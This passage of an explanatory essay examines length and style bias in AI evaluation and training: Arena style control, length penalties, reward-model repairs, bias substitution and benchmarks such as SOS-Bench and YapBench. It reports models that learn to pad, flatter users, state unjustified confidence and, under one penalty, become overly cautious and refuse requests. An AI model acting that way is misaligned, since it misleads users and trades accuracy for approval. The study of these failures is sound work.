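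Length could also be assigned at random, by telling models to be brief on some prompts and detailed on others. Length would then no longer depend on how much a model had to say. But a model told to write more will usually add information as well as words, so the trial would measure how much voters value longer answers without showing whether that value came from padding or useful content.

Experts could settle that by checking the answers. In the example of A and B, they could judge how much of A's extra text is correct and useful, and so how much of the 0.2 A should keep. Such checks can also catch problems that votes miss. *Preferred, Not Safer* found that higher preference scores were linked to lower safety ratings in both short and long medical cases.

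Expert checking is slow, however, and a checklist doesn't guarantee better judgments. The lawyers in Yang and colleagues' study took a median of 4.73 minutes to grade with a list of criteria and 1.92 minutes to compare two documents, but their comparisons matched the intended quality ranking more closely. Leaderboard operators could have experts check a small random sample and use the results to decide how much of the length effect to remove.

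In 2024, LMSYS said it looked forward to running randomized trials on length and Markdown. No arena appears to have published one, and Zilinskas and colleagues were still calling for such a trial in September 2026. The closest substitutes are the small experiments with lawyers and annotators, which did not use an arena's own voters.

### The question each score answers

A plain score measures how often visitors prefer a model's answers, as the model actually writes them, to those of other models on the prompts they bring. It reflects everything that sways a vote, including useful detail and padding. The plain score is the right one for predicting which model the site's visitors will choose.

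*From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (2024), which describes Arena-Hard, an automated benchmark built from Arena prompts, sums up the question behind the controlled score as "What would the preference be if everyone has the same style?" The score estimates how often visitors would prefer a model's answers if both sides' answers had the same length and amount of formatting and were otherwise unchanged. Nobody has voted on most of those adjusted answers, and some couldn't exist, because a model can't always say the same things in half the words.

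## Removing length from the reward

Style control corrects a model's score but leaves its answers as long as before. To get shorter answers, a developer has to change what training rewards. Researchers have tried changing the training objective, the reward model's scores, the reward model itself and the preference data. These changes often shorten answers, but some also make them worse or encourage another unwanted trait.

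### Ways to take length out

The most direct repair adds a length penalty to the training objective:

repaired reward = reward − λ × (tokens / 100)

Here λ is the number of points an answer loses for every 100 tokens. Suppose someone asks again why bread goes stale. Answer A explains the starch in 60 tokens and scores 12. Answer B takes 160 tokens, adds the advice about refrigerators and freezers, and scores 15. With λ = 4, A's repaired reward is 12 − 2.4 = 9.6 and B's is 15 − 6.4 = 8.6, so training now favors A. With λ = 2, B would stay ahead, 11.8 to 10.8. The penalty depends only on the number of tokens, so B would lose as many points if its extra 100 tokens repeated the explanation of starch.

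*Post-hoc Reward Calibration* (Huang, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) estimates from data how much to subtract. It fits a smooth curve to a finished reward model's scores for many answers, giving the typical score at each length, and subtracts that curve. If answers of 60 tokens typically score 11 and answers of 160 tokens typically score 13, A's score drops from 12 to 1 and B's from 15 to 2. B stays ahead because length accounts for only two of its three extra points. The method needs no retraining, but it assumes that true quality doesn't depend on length, so it also subtracts any advantage that longer answers deserve.

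Other fixes change the reward model. ODIN, which Lichang Chen and colleagues introduced in 2024, gives it two output heads. Training pushes one head to correlate with answer length and the other, the quality head, not to, and the developer then discards the length head. According to Lamparth and colleagues, models trained with ODIN's quality head scored higher than models trained with an ordinary reward model when their answers were equally long. Two other teams reran the method and found no such advantage, though one compared answers of different lengths and the other's training run may have failed.

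*Disentangling Length Bias in Preference Learning via Response-Conditioned Modeling* (Cai, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) adds length requirements to the prompts in the training data. A 150-word answer satisfies a request for at least 100 words but violates one for at most 100. The reward model can therefore learn that length matters when the user specifies it, instead of treating length as a sign of quality in every answer.

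Another approach is to change only the preference data. The simplest way is to balance the pairs so that the longer answer wins about as often as it loses. *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF through a Causal Lens* (Kim, Oh and Lee, 2026) instead adds counterfactual pairs, in which the answers differ in length but have similar content, or differ in content but have similar length. Lamparth and colleagues report that this raised a small model's length-controlled AlpacaEval win rate from 19.0% to 37.2% and shortened its answers. But Kim and colleagues tested how the reward model itself handled length only on pairs where people had preferred the shorter answer, so a reward model that always chose the shorter answer would get a perfect score.

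### Overcorrection

Balancing preference data by length can remove useful information along with the bias. When Singhal and colleagues balanced the WebGPT comparisons, the reward model's accuracy fell from 61.5% to 52.6%, barely better than chance.

In *Beyond Excess and Deficiency*, Bu, Huo and colleagues (2025) looked separately at prompts where people wanted the longer answer. As Lamparth and colleagues summarize the results, balanced data and separate heads both weakened the link between reward and length, but more than doubled the reward model's failure rate on these prompts. A model trained with the balanced reward wrote 125 tokens on average, down from 198 before reinforcement learning. With GPT-4o as the judge, its answers won 25% of comparisons against those of a model trained with the ordinary reward and lost 45%.

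Bu and colleagues' own fix keeps the length head and learns how much weight to give it on each prompt. The resulting model won 37% of comparisons with the ordinary model and lost 28%, while writing 228 tokens instead of 261. These results come from a single training run, so the gain may be partly luck, but the approach makes sense if some users want detail and others don't.

Park and colleagues' length penalty for DPO could also make answers worse. On Reddit summaries, in the setting where the model could drift furthest from its starting point, it lowered the win rate from about 56% to about 45%. Park and colleagues didn't consider the drop statistically significant, but Lamparth and colleagues estimate that it was. In the other settings, the penalty made little difference to the win rate.

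Reward models can also overcorrect before anyone applies a repair to them. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models on school math problems, where a program can check the answer. For each problem, they had a Llama model write a wrong solution, averaging 184 words, and a correct one, averaging 171. The Llama model then expanded the correct solution to an average of 477 words. The table shows how often, in percent, each reward model preferred the correct solution to the wrong one. The last column shows the result after Fein and colleagues applied a repair.

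| Reward model | Concise correct solution | Verbose correct solution | Verbose, after the repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (2023) | 49.5 | 83.7 | 46.6 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3 | 67.5 | 75.9 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9 | 71.0 | 81.4 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2 | 56.2 | 75.5 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2 | 67.7 | 69.8 |

The oldest model was biased toward longer solutions. It couldn't tell correct solutions from wrong ones of about the same length, but usually chose the correct one when it was much longer. The four newer models had the opposite bias. They still preferred the correct solution more often than not, but making it wordier led them to choose the wrong one more often. For AllenAI-Llama-8B, the share of wrong choices rose from 19% to 44%.

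Fein and colleagues attribute this to efforts to remove length bias from the newer models' training data. That is plausible, but they didn't compare the same model with and without such efforts. The rewriting may also have introduced new errors into some correct solutions.

The newer models don't penalize length on every task, however. When Lamparth and colleagues had the same reward models score many answers to each AlpacaEval prompt, three of the four newer ones gave slightly higher scores to longer answers. A correction that lowers the reward for length on those prompts could worsen the problem on math.

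The repair in the last column changes the reward model's internal activations, the numbers from which it computes the score. Fein and colleagues average these activations over verbose solutions and over concise ones. The difference between the two averages is a direction that represents verbosity, which they remove from the activations for every new answer. The newer models then chose verbose correct solutions nearly as often as concise ones. Average accuracy on RewardBench2, a general test of reward models, fell only from 70.1% to 69.3%.

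### How removing one bias can strengthen another

Length can also affect traits that the repair doesn't target. *Bias substitution* occurs when a developer removes one flawed feature from the reward and optimization pressure shifts to another.

The formula for the best policy, Sw/β, shows how this can happen. Suppose β = 1 and a reward model gives length and unjustified confidence a weight of 0.5 each, with both traits measured in standard deviations. In the starting model's answers, the two traits have a correlation of −0.5, because hedges and qualifications add words. Training then raises unjustified confidence by 0.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 standard deviations, because the reward for length partly offsets the reward for confidence.

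If the developer removes the reward for length, confidence rises by 0.5 instead. The reward for confidence has not changed, but its effect has doubled because nothing opposes it.

The result depends on the starting model:

| Correlation between length and confidence | Rise in confidence with the original reward | Rise after removing length |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
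| +0.5 | 0.75 | 0.50 |

Removing length from the same reward model makes one model more overconfident, leaves a second model's confidence unchanged and makes a third less overconfident. This happens because overconfidence is correlated with length, and quality can rise or fall in the same way if it is correlated with length too.

Lamparth and colleagues classify the results of a repair by comparing a model trained with the repaired reward to one trained with the original reward:

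| Quality | Other unwanted traits stay the same | Another unwanted trait changes |
|---|---|---|
| Rises | Successful repair | Contaminated success |
| Stays the same | No visible effect | Neutral bias substitution |
| Falls | Overcorrection | Harmful bias substitution |

The right-hand column covers any change in another unwanted trait, even a decrease, so a repair that made answers better, shorter and less flattering would count as a contaminated success. That seems too harsh. In practice, the researchers allow for small changes that could be noise.

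### What a test on fixed answers can miss

Developers usually test a corrected reward model on a fixed set of answers, often by checking how many human preferences it predicts. But training makes the language model write new answers, and the correction may work differently on those. For example, if a developer measures how strongly reward correlates with length in the test set and subtracts exactly that much, the corrected reward will show no length bias there, but it can still have one on the answers the trained model writes.

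Lamparth and colleagues prove that no test on fixed answers can reliably distinguish a successful repair from a contaminated success, harmful substitution or overcorrection. They construct four cases with the same reward model, repair and test answers, so every test gives the same score in all four, even if the tester knows the true quality of each answer. Only the starting model differs, as in the table of correlations, but training leads to a different outcome in each case. Adding more test answers, or a special subset for flattery, doesn't solve the problem.

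The theorem shows that such cases exist, but not how common they are. Scores on fixed answers can still be useful predictors. Wen and colleagues (2025), cited by Lamparth and colleagues, found that a reward model's test accuracy had a rank correlation of 0.75 with how well best-of-n sampling worked and 0.61 with how well PPO worked. Correlations of this size can help a developer choose between reward models, but they are too low to establish that a particular repair succeeded.

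A second theorem states that testers can always identify the correct outcome if they train one model with the original reward and one with the repaired reward, then measure the quality of both models' answers and every unwanted trait on a list. This is nearly true by definition, since the same measurements define the outcomes, but it is useful as a checklist. Testers would need a complete list of unwanted traits and a trustworthy measure of quality. Both are hard to get, and people use reward models because they lack such a measure.

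The first theorem doesn't apply to length-controlled AlpacaEval and Chatbot Arena, because they evaluate answers from the trained model itself. But neither reports how the model's other unwanted traits have changed, so their results can't show whether a success is contaminated by those changes.

#### The same curve, tested two ways

Lamparth and colleagues also show the gap between the two kinds of test when Huang and colleagues' fitted curve is used as the correction. They had a small Llama model write 64 answers to each prompt, then had five reward models pick the best one with and without the correction.

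The correction reduced the average size of the correlation between reward and length from 0.316 to 0.037 across all answers to AlpacaEval prompts. But best-of-n sampling compares only answers to the same prompt. Within prompts, the average size rose slightly, from 0.103 to 0.116, and four of the five reward models now favored shorter answers. On school math problems, the within-prompt average rose from 0.076 to 0.096, and all five models favored longer answers.

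The difference arises because some prompts, such as a request for an essay, call for longer answers than others, such as a request for a date. A curve fitted to all the answers together mixes these differences in length between prompts with differences in length between answers to the same prompt, and only the second kind affects which answer wins.

The harm was small. The corrected reward models' choices had length-controlled win rates of 48.2% to 51.2% against the original choices. On the math problems, one reward model's accuracy fell from 71.5% to 67.9%, while the others changed by less than a point. The linear repair from *One Bias After Another* did better for most of the reward models, but Fein and Lamparth, who developed it, also ran this comparison. Huang and colleagues' own tests were also favorable, with length-controlled win rates rising by about 7 to 9.5 points after DPO training.

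### A length penalty that made a model less accurate

To test for bias substitution in training, Lamparth and colleagues used GRPO and a length penalty to train Llama 3.2, an open model with 3 billion parameters. They compared penalties of 0, 4 and 8 points per 100 tokens and ran each setting with four random seeds. The reward model was Skywork-Llama-8B, one of the five in *One Bias After Another*.

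Fein and colleagues gave the reward model Skywork-Llama-8B the same wrong answer with and without the words "I'm not entirely sure, but I think". On each of four datasets, the model scored the hedged version higher at most 10% of the time. Adding the hedge to a correct answer also made the model score it above a wrong one 27 percentage points less often, on average. A length penalty discourages hedging further, because hedges add words.

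After training, Lamparth and colleagues asked the models open-ended trivia questions from TriviaQA and had them state how likely each answer was to be correct. They also gave the models MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test.

| | Before training | No penalty | Penalty of 4 | Penalty of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average length (tokens) | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| Average stated confidence | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
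| TriviaQA accuracy | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| Calibration error | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.41 |
| Discrimination | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.65 |
| MMLU accuracy | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.62 |

The larger penalty shortened answers by a sixth compared with training without a penalty, but the model got many more trivia questions wrong. It also became slightly more confident, and its stated confidence became less useful for telling right answers from wrong ones. Training without the penalty had none of these effects, so reinforcement learning alone doesn't explain them. The model's MMLU score held steady, so it probably had not become worse at everything.

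Lamparth and colleagues classify this as harmful bias substitution, since quality fell and confidence rose. Average confidence exceeded accuracy by 0.24 without the penalty and by 0.43 with the larger penalty. Lower accuracy accounts for 0.15 of this 0.19 increase, and higher confidence for only 0.04. The experiment therefore shows that the penalty had a harmful side effect, but it's less clear that pressure towards confidence caused most of it.

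The researchers didn't test their explanation directly by checking whether the reward model relied more on confidence after the penalty. They also didn't measure whether the model refused more questions. They consider an increase in refusals unlikely, but it would also lower accuracy.

The size of the effect is uncertain too. The 95% interval for TriviaQA accuracy under the larger penalty is 0.29 to 0.52, and the changes under the smaller penalty could be due to chance. All the runs used one small language model, one reward model and one set of training prompts, with answers of at most 256 tokens. A larger model trained on longer answers might have more padding to cut before losing useful content. The runs show that a standard length penalty can do this kind of damage, but not how often it does so in commercial models.

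Some evidence from other models supports this. Lamparth and colleagues describe work by Miao and colleagues (2025), who applied a similar penalty to three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and found that they became overly cautious and refused requests. Excessive caution is also an unwanted trait, though nearly the opposite of overconfidence. However, Miao and colleagues showed this effect only through examples and didn't measure whether models trained without the penalty refused less.

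A reward for brevity might also favor flattery, such as telling people they did nothing wrong. Lamparth and colleagues analyzed 14,375 answers from eight models to posts on a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, using only posts where other users had said yes. Answers that endorsed the poster's behavior were about 125 characters shorter than those that didn't, after allowing for differences between models and posts. In the training experiment, though, the length penalty didn't significantly change how often the model abandoned an answer when a user questioned it.

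### Thirty published repairs

Lamparth and colleagues then checked what 30 published works had measured. None reported enough measurements to show that it had removed a bias without moving it elsewhere or making answers worse.

Five works showed lower quality in at least one setting, although for two of them this result came from the new tests with 64 answers per prompt. One of those two was Fein and colleagues' own linear repair, which made one of five reward models worse. Another 12 reported better answers from the trained or selected model but didn't measure enough of its other unwanted traits. The remaining 13 either didn't measure answer quality or didn't isolate the repair's effect.

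Nearly all of these works appeared before anyone had proposed the standard, and the 12 with better answers may include complete successes, so this isn't evidence that most of the repairs failed. But none of the 30 works measured how much confidence trained models expressed in their answers, even though other research had already shown that reward models favor expressed confidence.

Lamparth and colleagues recommend testing a repair with at least two starting models and reporting changes in length, confidence and sycophancy alongside correctness. They also recommend reporting how much the repair changes the spread of reward scores, because changing the spread affects training in the same way as changing β.

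### Repairing several features at once

If removing one feature can strengthen another, an obvious response is to correct several together. Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *BIASREDUCER*, do this for seven attributes: length, verbosity, formatting, emojis and exclamation marks, confidence, hedging, and sycophancy. The method edits only the last step of the reward model, which multiplies the activations by a list of weights w to produce the score. The edit for each attribute is

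new w = w − λ × (w·C / C·C) × C

C is the direction in which the activations change with the attribute. With λ = 1, the score no longer rises or falls with the attribute, at least on the data used to find C. With λ = 0.5, half of the relationship remains, and with λ = 1.5, it reverses at half its original strength.

For each attribute, Liu and colleagues choose the value of λ that changes scores most while lowering accuracy on ordinary preference data by at most two percentage points. On a new dataset, the method ranks the attributes by how strongly they affect the reward and how much their edits change it, then combines up to four edits. This doesn't require data on which answers people preferred.

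Across five reward models, average accuracy rose from 52.5% to 60.8% on the hard part of RM-Bench, from 32.8% to 50.8% on a set of Arena votes, and from 67.0% to 73.9% on JudgeBiasBench. But the first two tests contain only pairs where the plainer answer should win. In the Arena set, people always preferred the shorter answer, so always picking it would score 100%. Large gains on such tests could come from removing a bias or from reversing it. For one reward model, the method set λ to 1.5 for length on the Arena votes, past neutral. The limit on lost accuracy guards against extreme overcorrection, but it might not reveal the kind of trade-off that Shinoda and colleagues found, where accuracy improved on plain answers and fell on elaborate ones.

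The training results are stronger evidence. Liu and colleagues trained two language models with the original and edited versions of a Mistral reward model. Claude Sonnet 5 then judged the models' answers to 100 new prompts, rating quality from 1 to 10 and marking answers that were needlessly wordy or sycophantic.

| Model | Reward | Quality | Wordy answers | Sycophantic answers | Average words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
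| Qwen3-4B | Before training | 4.24 | 53% | 6% | 274 |
| Qwen3-4B | Original | 4.29 | 74% | 8% | 331 |
| Qwen3-4B | Edited | 4.53 | 58% | 4% | 285 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Before training | 3.85 | 66% | 6% | 301 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Original | 4.02 | 70% | 11% | 318 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Edited | 4.01 | 55% | 3% | 291 |

Both models wrote shorter answers with the edited reward than with the original, and the judge found fewer of them wordy or sycophantic. Quality was higher for Qwen and practically unchanged for Llama. The original reward had made Qwen much wordier, and the edit prevented most of that increase.

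The evaluation of BiasReducer comes closer to meeting Lamparth and colleagues' standard than a test on fixed answers would, because Liu and colleagues examined the answers of trained models, used two starting models and measured more than length. They also had the judge check for unsupported confidence, but their tables don't include what it found, even though expressed confidence was the trait that rose in the length-penalty experiment. They relied on the judge's overall rating of quality and didn't test factual accuracy separately, although most of the harm from the length penalty was to accuracy.

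The sycophancy result also needs checking. Fein and colleagues found that a linear edit couldn't reduce agreement with users who were wrong without reducing agreement with users who were right or causing other problems. BiasReducer's edits are linear too, and its sycophancy score counted only unwarranted agreement, so a model that had started to contradict correct users would not have scored worse. The test also used only 100 prompts, so Llama's improvement from 11% to 3% is a difference of eight answers.

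## How much apparent progress was style

Training Qwen3-4B on the unedited reward made its answers much wordier and hardly any better, but anyone watching only the reward would probably have seen steady progress. People have also judged language models' progress by win rates from LLM judges, votes on Arena and accuracy on tasks with checkable answers. Style can explain nearly all of the gain on some of these measures and none on others.

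### Reward during training

The best estimates come from Singhal and colleagues, who compared answers of about the same length. In the small models they trained on noisy public data, length could account for between about half and nearly all of the gain in reward, and rewarding length alone produced similar win rates. Some of the added length was useful content, so padding accounts for less of the gain than length does. These estimates may not hold for the newest commercial models.

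### Win rates from LLM judges

Asking GPT-4 Turbo for more detail raised its win rate on AlpacaEval, so a higher win rate is weak evidence of a better model. But when Hu and colleagues compared answers of similar length, at least half of Tülu 2's gain from DPO remained. The remaining gain could come from better content or from formatting and tone.

One way to find out is to give the same models questions with known answers. *Style Outweighs Substance* (Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues, 2024) combines 19 existing benchmarks into SOS-Bench, which has 152,380 test items in three groups. World knowledge covers science, math, coding and reasoning. Instruction following tests whether answers meet explicit requirements. Safety covers harmful requests, toxic language, social bias and needless refusals. The researchers treat these groups as measures of honesty, helpfulness and harmlessness, respectively.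 World knowledge is a weak measure of honesty, since a model can have learned a fact and still misstate it, as the researchers partly acknowledge.

The question mattered because much of the research on training methods relied on LLM judges. Of the 19 published methods that Feuer and colleagues list, eight had only LLM-judge results in the main text of their papers.

#### How well preferences track other tests

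Before turning to SOS-Bench, Feuer and colleagues compared four existing rankings of eight leading models. HELM and LiveBench use questions with reference answers, Chatbot Arena uses human votes, and Arena-Hard uses an LLM judge on 500 prompts.

| Rankings compared | Correlation |
|---|---|
| LiveBench and HELM | 0.94 |
| Arena-Hard and Chatbot Arena | 0.81 |
| HELM and Chatbot Arena | 0.68 |
| LiveBench and Chatbot Arena | 0.65 |
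| LiveBench and Arena-Hard | 0.51 |
| HELM and Arena-Hard | 0.40 |

The paper's abstract goes further than these figures support when it states that judges' preferences "do not correlate" with concrete measures of safety, knowledge and instruction following. The correlations are all positive, though weaker than those between tests of the same kind. With only eight models, a correlation of 0.40 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.4 to almost 0.9. Choosing only leading models also tends to lower correlations, because those models differ less from one another.

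#### What the judges weighted

Feuer and colleagues asked judges to rate correctness, completeness, safety, style and conciseness on Arena-Hard, and to give an overall verdict. Across models, style ratings had an average correlation of 0.999 with overall scores for a panel of four judges. The correlation was 0.96 for completeness, 0.88 for correctness, 0.73 for safety and only 0.11 for conciseness.

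These ratings are not enough to conclude that the judges looked only at style. Each judge gave all its ratings together and may have picked a favorite first, then chosen the other ratings to match. Correctness was also closely correlated with the verdict, and safety could have little effect on it because most models had nearly the same safety scores.

Changing the answers gives better evidence. The researchers altered one important fact in each of their highest-scoring model's answers, for example by changing "always" to "never". They instructed GPT-4o-mini to make the other changes without altering the facts.

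| Change to every answer | Drop in Arena-Hard score |
|---|---|
| Repetitive, bland wording | 8% |
| One important fact wrong | 13% |
| As short as possible | 63% |
| Sarcastic tone | 96% |

A judge that gave most weight to accuracy would have penalized the false answers more. But the comparison is uneven, because adding a single error to a long answer changes it less than making it sarcastic or compressing it as far as possible. The sarcastic answers were designed to have an "obnoxious and irritating" tone, which few users would tolerate, and extreme compression can make an answer hard to follow. The judge was also GPT-4o-mini, a cheap model from 2024. The experiment shows that this judge penalized serious errors lightly, but it doesn't give a general rate at which judges trade accuracy for style.

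In another test, Feuer and colleagues replaced Arena-Hard's carefully filtered prompts with questions from forums such as AskHistorians. The ranking hardly changed, so the scores apparently depended little on the subject of the questions.

#### What preference training improved

The experiment most relevant to judging progress compares three models before and after DPO. All three started from the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 and differed in the data used for supervised training, where a model learns to imitate example answers.

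| Supervised data | World knowledge | Instruction following | Safety | Arena-Hard win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu | 25.5 → 24.5 | 43.8 → 44.5 | 50.6 → 51.0 | 4.3 → 12.4 |
| Magpie | 23.6 → 21.8 | 36.6 → 38.5 | 43.9 → 48.9 | 18.0 → 40.8 |
| UltraChat | 23.2 → 21.4 | 41.4 → 39.4 | 47.9 → 48.5 | 9.2 → 13.8 |

The Tülu and Magpie models each gained about 200 Elo-style points with the judge while losing a little world knowledge. All the changes in instruction following were within the margin of error. Safety clearly improved for the Magpie model, so its gain was not all style. The UltraChat row is less certain, because the paper's comparison of training methods lists a win rate of 4.36 for that model before DPO and a safety score of 46.8 after it.

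Four other methods of training on preferences in that comparison all at least doubled the judged win rate, but none improved every group in SOS-Bench. More supervised data was associated with higher scores in all three groups, but Arena-Hard scores did not follow this pattern.

None of this proves that the extra wins came from style. The preference-trained models may have become clearer or more useful in ways that SOS-Bench can't detect, since much of it consists of short, closed questions. But their win rates rose far more than anything else the researchers measured, and the LLM judge was known to be lenient about errors. For small open models and judges from 2023 and 2024, style could plausibly explain, in some cases, most of the gain in win rate. Feuer and colleagues warn against extending their results to every LLM-judge benchmark, and newer judges seem to have less length bias.

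### Arena scores

When Arena released the history of its leaderboards, it reported that the average score of the top five text models had risen from a little over 1,000 in May 2023 to nearly 1,500. A 450-point rise means the newer models should win about 93% of votes against the older ones.

The 2024 style coefficients allow a rough check on how much of the rise longer answers could have produced. One standard deviation of extra length was worth 43 points. If the standard deviation is one-third, that corresponds to an answer twice as long as its rival. Ten doublings would add 430 points, slightly less than the rise, and would turn a 200-word answer into one of about 200,000 words. If the standard deviation were half as large, each doubling would be worth 86 points, and answers would still have had to become 32 times as long to gain the same 430 points. Formatting was worth much less than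 length.

The coefficient may have been different in 2023, and the calculation leaves out flattery and other ways of pleasing voters. Still, the calculation makes it very unlikely that longer answers produced most of the long-term rise.

#### From one generation to the next

The smaller gains between successive models are more open to doubt. In Arena's rankings from August 2024, GPT-4o stood 11 places above the older GPT-4 Turbo without style control and nine places above it with style control. Claude 3.5 Sonnet stood ten places above Claude 3 Opus without style control and six with it. Both gains therefore remain after style control. The changes in rank can't be used to calculate what share of each gain came from style, because the number of places between two models depends on how many other models rank between them. GPT-4o was also second in the controlled ranking, so it could have risen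 only one more place.

Scores are better than ranks for this purpose. In Arena's model, the gain in plain score is roughly the gain in style-controlled score plus the effect of any change in style. On Arena's text leaderboard in late 2026, Claude Fable 5 scored 1506 and Claude Opus 4.6, which had joined four months earlier, scored 1505. Gemma 3 12B scored 1342, and a preference-trained version of the smaller Gemma 2 9B scored 1280. These scores appear to be style-controlled, since that is the default. The other columns show the estimated gain in the plain ranking if the newer model's answers were shorter or longer than the older one's, using the 2024 coefficient and assuming the same formatting.

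| Newer model compared with older | Controlled gain | Half as long | 50% longer | Twice as long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 4.6 | 1 | −42 | 27 | 44 |
| Gemma 3 12B and Gemma 2 9B | 62 | 19 | 88 | 105 |

For the two Claude models, a modest change in length could turn a tie into a clear lead or a clear loss. The newer Gemma model keeps its lead in all three cases, though it would lose much of that lead in the plain ranking if its answers were half as long. The last three columns are hypothetical and don't show the actual length of these models' answers.

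Subtracting a model's gain in the controlled ranking from its gain in the plain one would not give the share of progress due to style, even if both gains were known exactly. The correction removes credit for useful detail along with credit for padding, and it misses the effect of features it doesn't measure. A model that learns to answer more briefly can gain more in the controlled ranking than in the plain one, which would make the share negative. The small difference between the two Claude scores is also well within sampling error.

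Scores are also hard to compare across years because the mix of votes changes. When Arena began counting votes from ordinary chats that it had turned into comparisons, it noted that these prompts tended to be longer and harder, and to involve more coding. A model that is good at such prompts can gain points without any change in the model or in voters' tastes.

On Arena, length and formatting can explain only a small part of the rise in scores since 2023, but they could explain all of the difference between two neighboring models in the plain ranking.

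### Did answers keep getting longer?

Length can raise scores from one generation to the next only if answers get longer. They did at first. On AlpacaEval, answers from the June 2023 version of GPT-4 averaged 1,140 characters, and those from GPT-4 Turbo averaged 2,049. Since then, the trend in length has varied by developer.

Borisov, Gröger and colleagues (2026), in *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?*, introduced YapBench, a benchmark of needless length. It has 304 prompts for which a very short answer is enough. Sixty are vague or empty, such as a smiley or the number 42, and call for a brief question or acknowledgment. Another 126 ask for a single fact, and 118 ask for one line of code. The researchers wrote a minimal answer to each. For "Who wrote 1984?" it is "George Orwell", which has 13 characters. The score for a prompt is

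needless length = max(0, characters in the answer − characters in the minimal answer)

The benchmark takes the median for each kind of prompt and averages the three medians. These are some of the results, in characters:

| Model | Average | Vague prompts | Single facts | One line of code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 23 | 18 | 36 | 14 |
| GPT-4 | 51 | 44 | 28 | 82 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 253 | 79 | 63 | 616 |
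| GPT-4o | 167 | 58 | 49 | 396 |
| GPT-5 | 101 | 273 | 9 | 21 |
| GPT-5.2 | 87 | 190 | 50 | 21 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 540 | 391 | 196 | 1,033 |
| Gemini 3 Pro (preview) | 226 | 335 | 87 | 257 |
| GLM-4.5 | 1,427 | 1,200 | 986 | 2,096 |
| GLM-4.7 | 66 | 139 | 59 | 2 |

Borisov and colleagues measured needless length in 76 models. GPT-3.5 Turbo, the oldest of them, had the lowest average. Among the 57 models with known release dates, needless length rose slightly over time, with a correlation of 0.21. That correlation is weak enough to be chance, and even if it is real, release date would explain only about 4% of the variation.

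The trend line also hides a reversal in some model families. Needless length in OpenAI's models rose about elevenfold from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4 Turbo, then fell by two-thirds by GPT-5.2. Google's Pro models and the GLM models, from the Chinese developer Z.ai, also became much terser. Other models became wordier. Claude Sonnet went from 200 characters in version 3.5 to 285 in version 4.5, and Gemini Flash went from 211 in version 2.5 to 339 in version 3.

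OpenAI's improvement came almost entirely from code. On vague prompts, GPT-5.2 wrote more than twice as much needless text as GPT-4 Turbo. When given only "42", the model explained the reference to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy* before asking what the user wanted. Some people would enjoy that, so the minimal answer isn't always the best.

Extra text can also introduce errors. When asked for the smallest planet in the solar system, Grok 4.1 Fast correctly named Mercury but then added that Pluto is larger in diameter, even though it gave diameters of 4,879 kilometers for Mercury and 2,377 for Pluto.

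Borisov and colleagues tested the models through their APIs, without the instructions that companies add in their chat products. Their published results end in December 2025, so they don't cover Claude Fable or GPT-6. Their prompts also don't test whether answers that should take a page have grown to two. Still, the results make it hard to credit increased padding for the progress from GPT-4 Turbo to GPT-5.2. If GPT-5.2 is also briefer in ordinary conversations, the plain Arena ranking understates its progress.

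### Tasks with checkable answers

FrontierMath is a set of very hard math problems from the research group Epoch AI, with definite answers that a program can check. According to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026), the best score on Tier 4, the hardest part of the set, was about 5% when it launched in July 2025. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%.

Better style can't produce such a gain, because formatting, compliments and long, confident explanations don't make a wrong answer right. Writing more can help a model solve a problem if the text is part of its reasoning, but then the extra length improves the answer rather than just impressing a rater. Scores on checkable tasks can be misleading for other reasons, such as training on the test questions. Epoch AI also revised Tier 4 between the two dates, so the problems were not identical. The revision might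 explain a few points, but hardly a change from almost no problems solved to almost all.

Persuasive style contributes essentially nothing to gains on benchmarks like this one. That doesn't show that gains on Arena are equally real, since most visitors there don't ask for research mathematics. A model can become far better at proofs while its advice on a job application gets longer and no more useful. Feuer and colleagues' small models showed the opposite pattern. After training, judges preferred them more often, even though they answered slightly fewer knowledge questions correctly.

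## What approval selects for

If approval is a flawed way to choose models, we would expect gaps between judges' preferences and models' knowledge, like the one in Feuer and colleagues' small models. People approve of an answer before they know what will come of using it, and some traits win approval without making the answer better. Because developers select on approval when they train models, pick a version to release and compete on leaderboards, those traits should spread, and accuracy or honesty should suffer wherever it reduces approval.

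This can happen even if no developer wants padded or flattering answers. But each step is an empirical claim, and the evidence is much stronger for some steps than for others.

### Judging an answer on sight

Someone who asks Arena how long cooked rice keeps in the refrigerator will probably vote soon after reading the answers. If the winning answer is wrong, the voter finds out days later or never, and the vote has already counted.

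Checking the facts before voting would be a lot of work. Arena audited the facts in its own battles in July 2026 and found that 76% of text battles contained at least one claim that someone could check on the web. Models made an average of five such claims per answer, so an unpaid visitor would have to check about ten across the two answers before each vote. Of all the claims, 87% were true. If errors were independent, about half of answers with five claims would contain a false one. Errors probably cluster, so the real share is likely lower.

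For many requests, though, users can see the consequences before they vote. They know at once whether a joke is funny, and a programmer can run a short piece of code. Regular users' ratings can also reflect some earlier consequences, since someone whose bread failed to rise may trust the model less next time. This works only if people connect the bad result with the advice. Someone who follows bad tax advice and is never audited has no reason to withdraw the thumbs-up.

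### Approval without improvement

In experiments, people trusted an answer more when its explanation was longer, and raters missed more errors when its tone was more assertive. Whether training on approval teaches models to exploit these weaknesses is a separate question.

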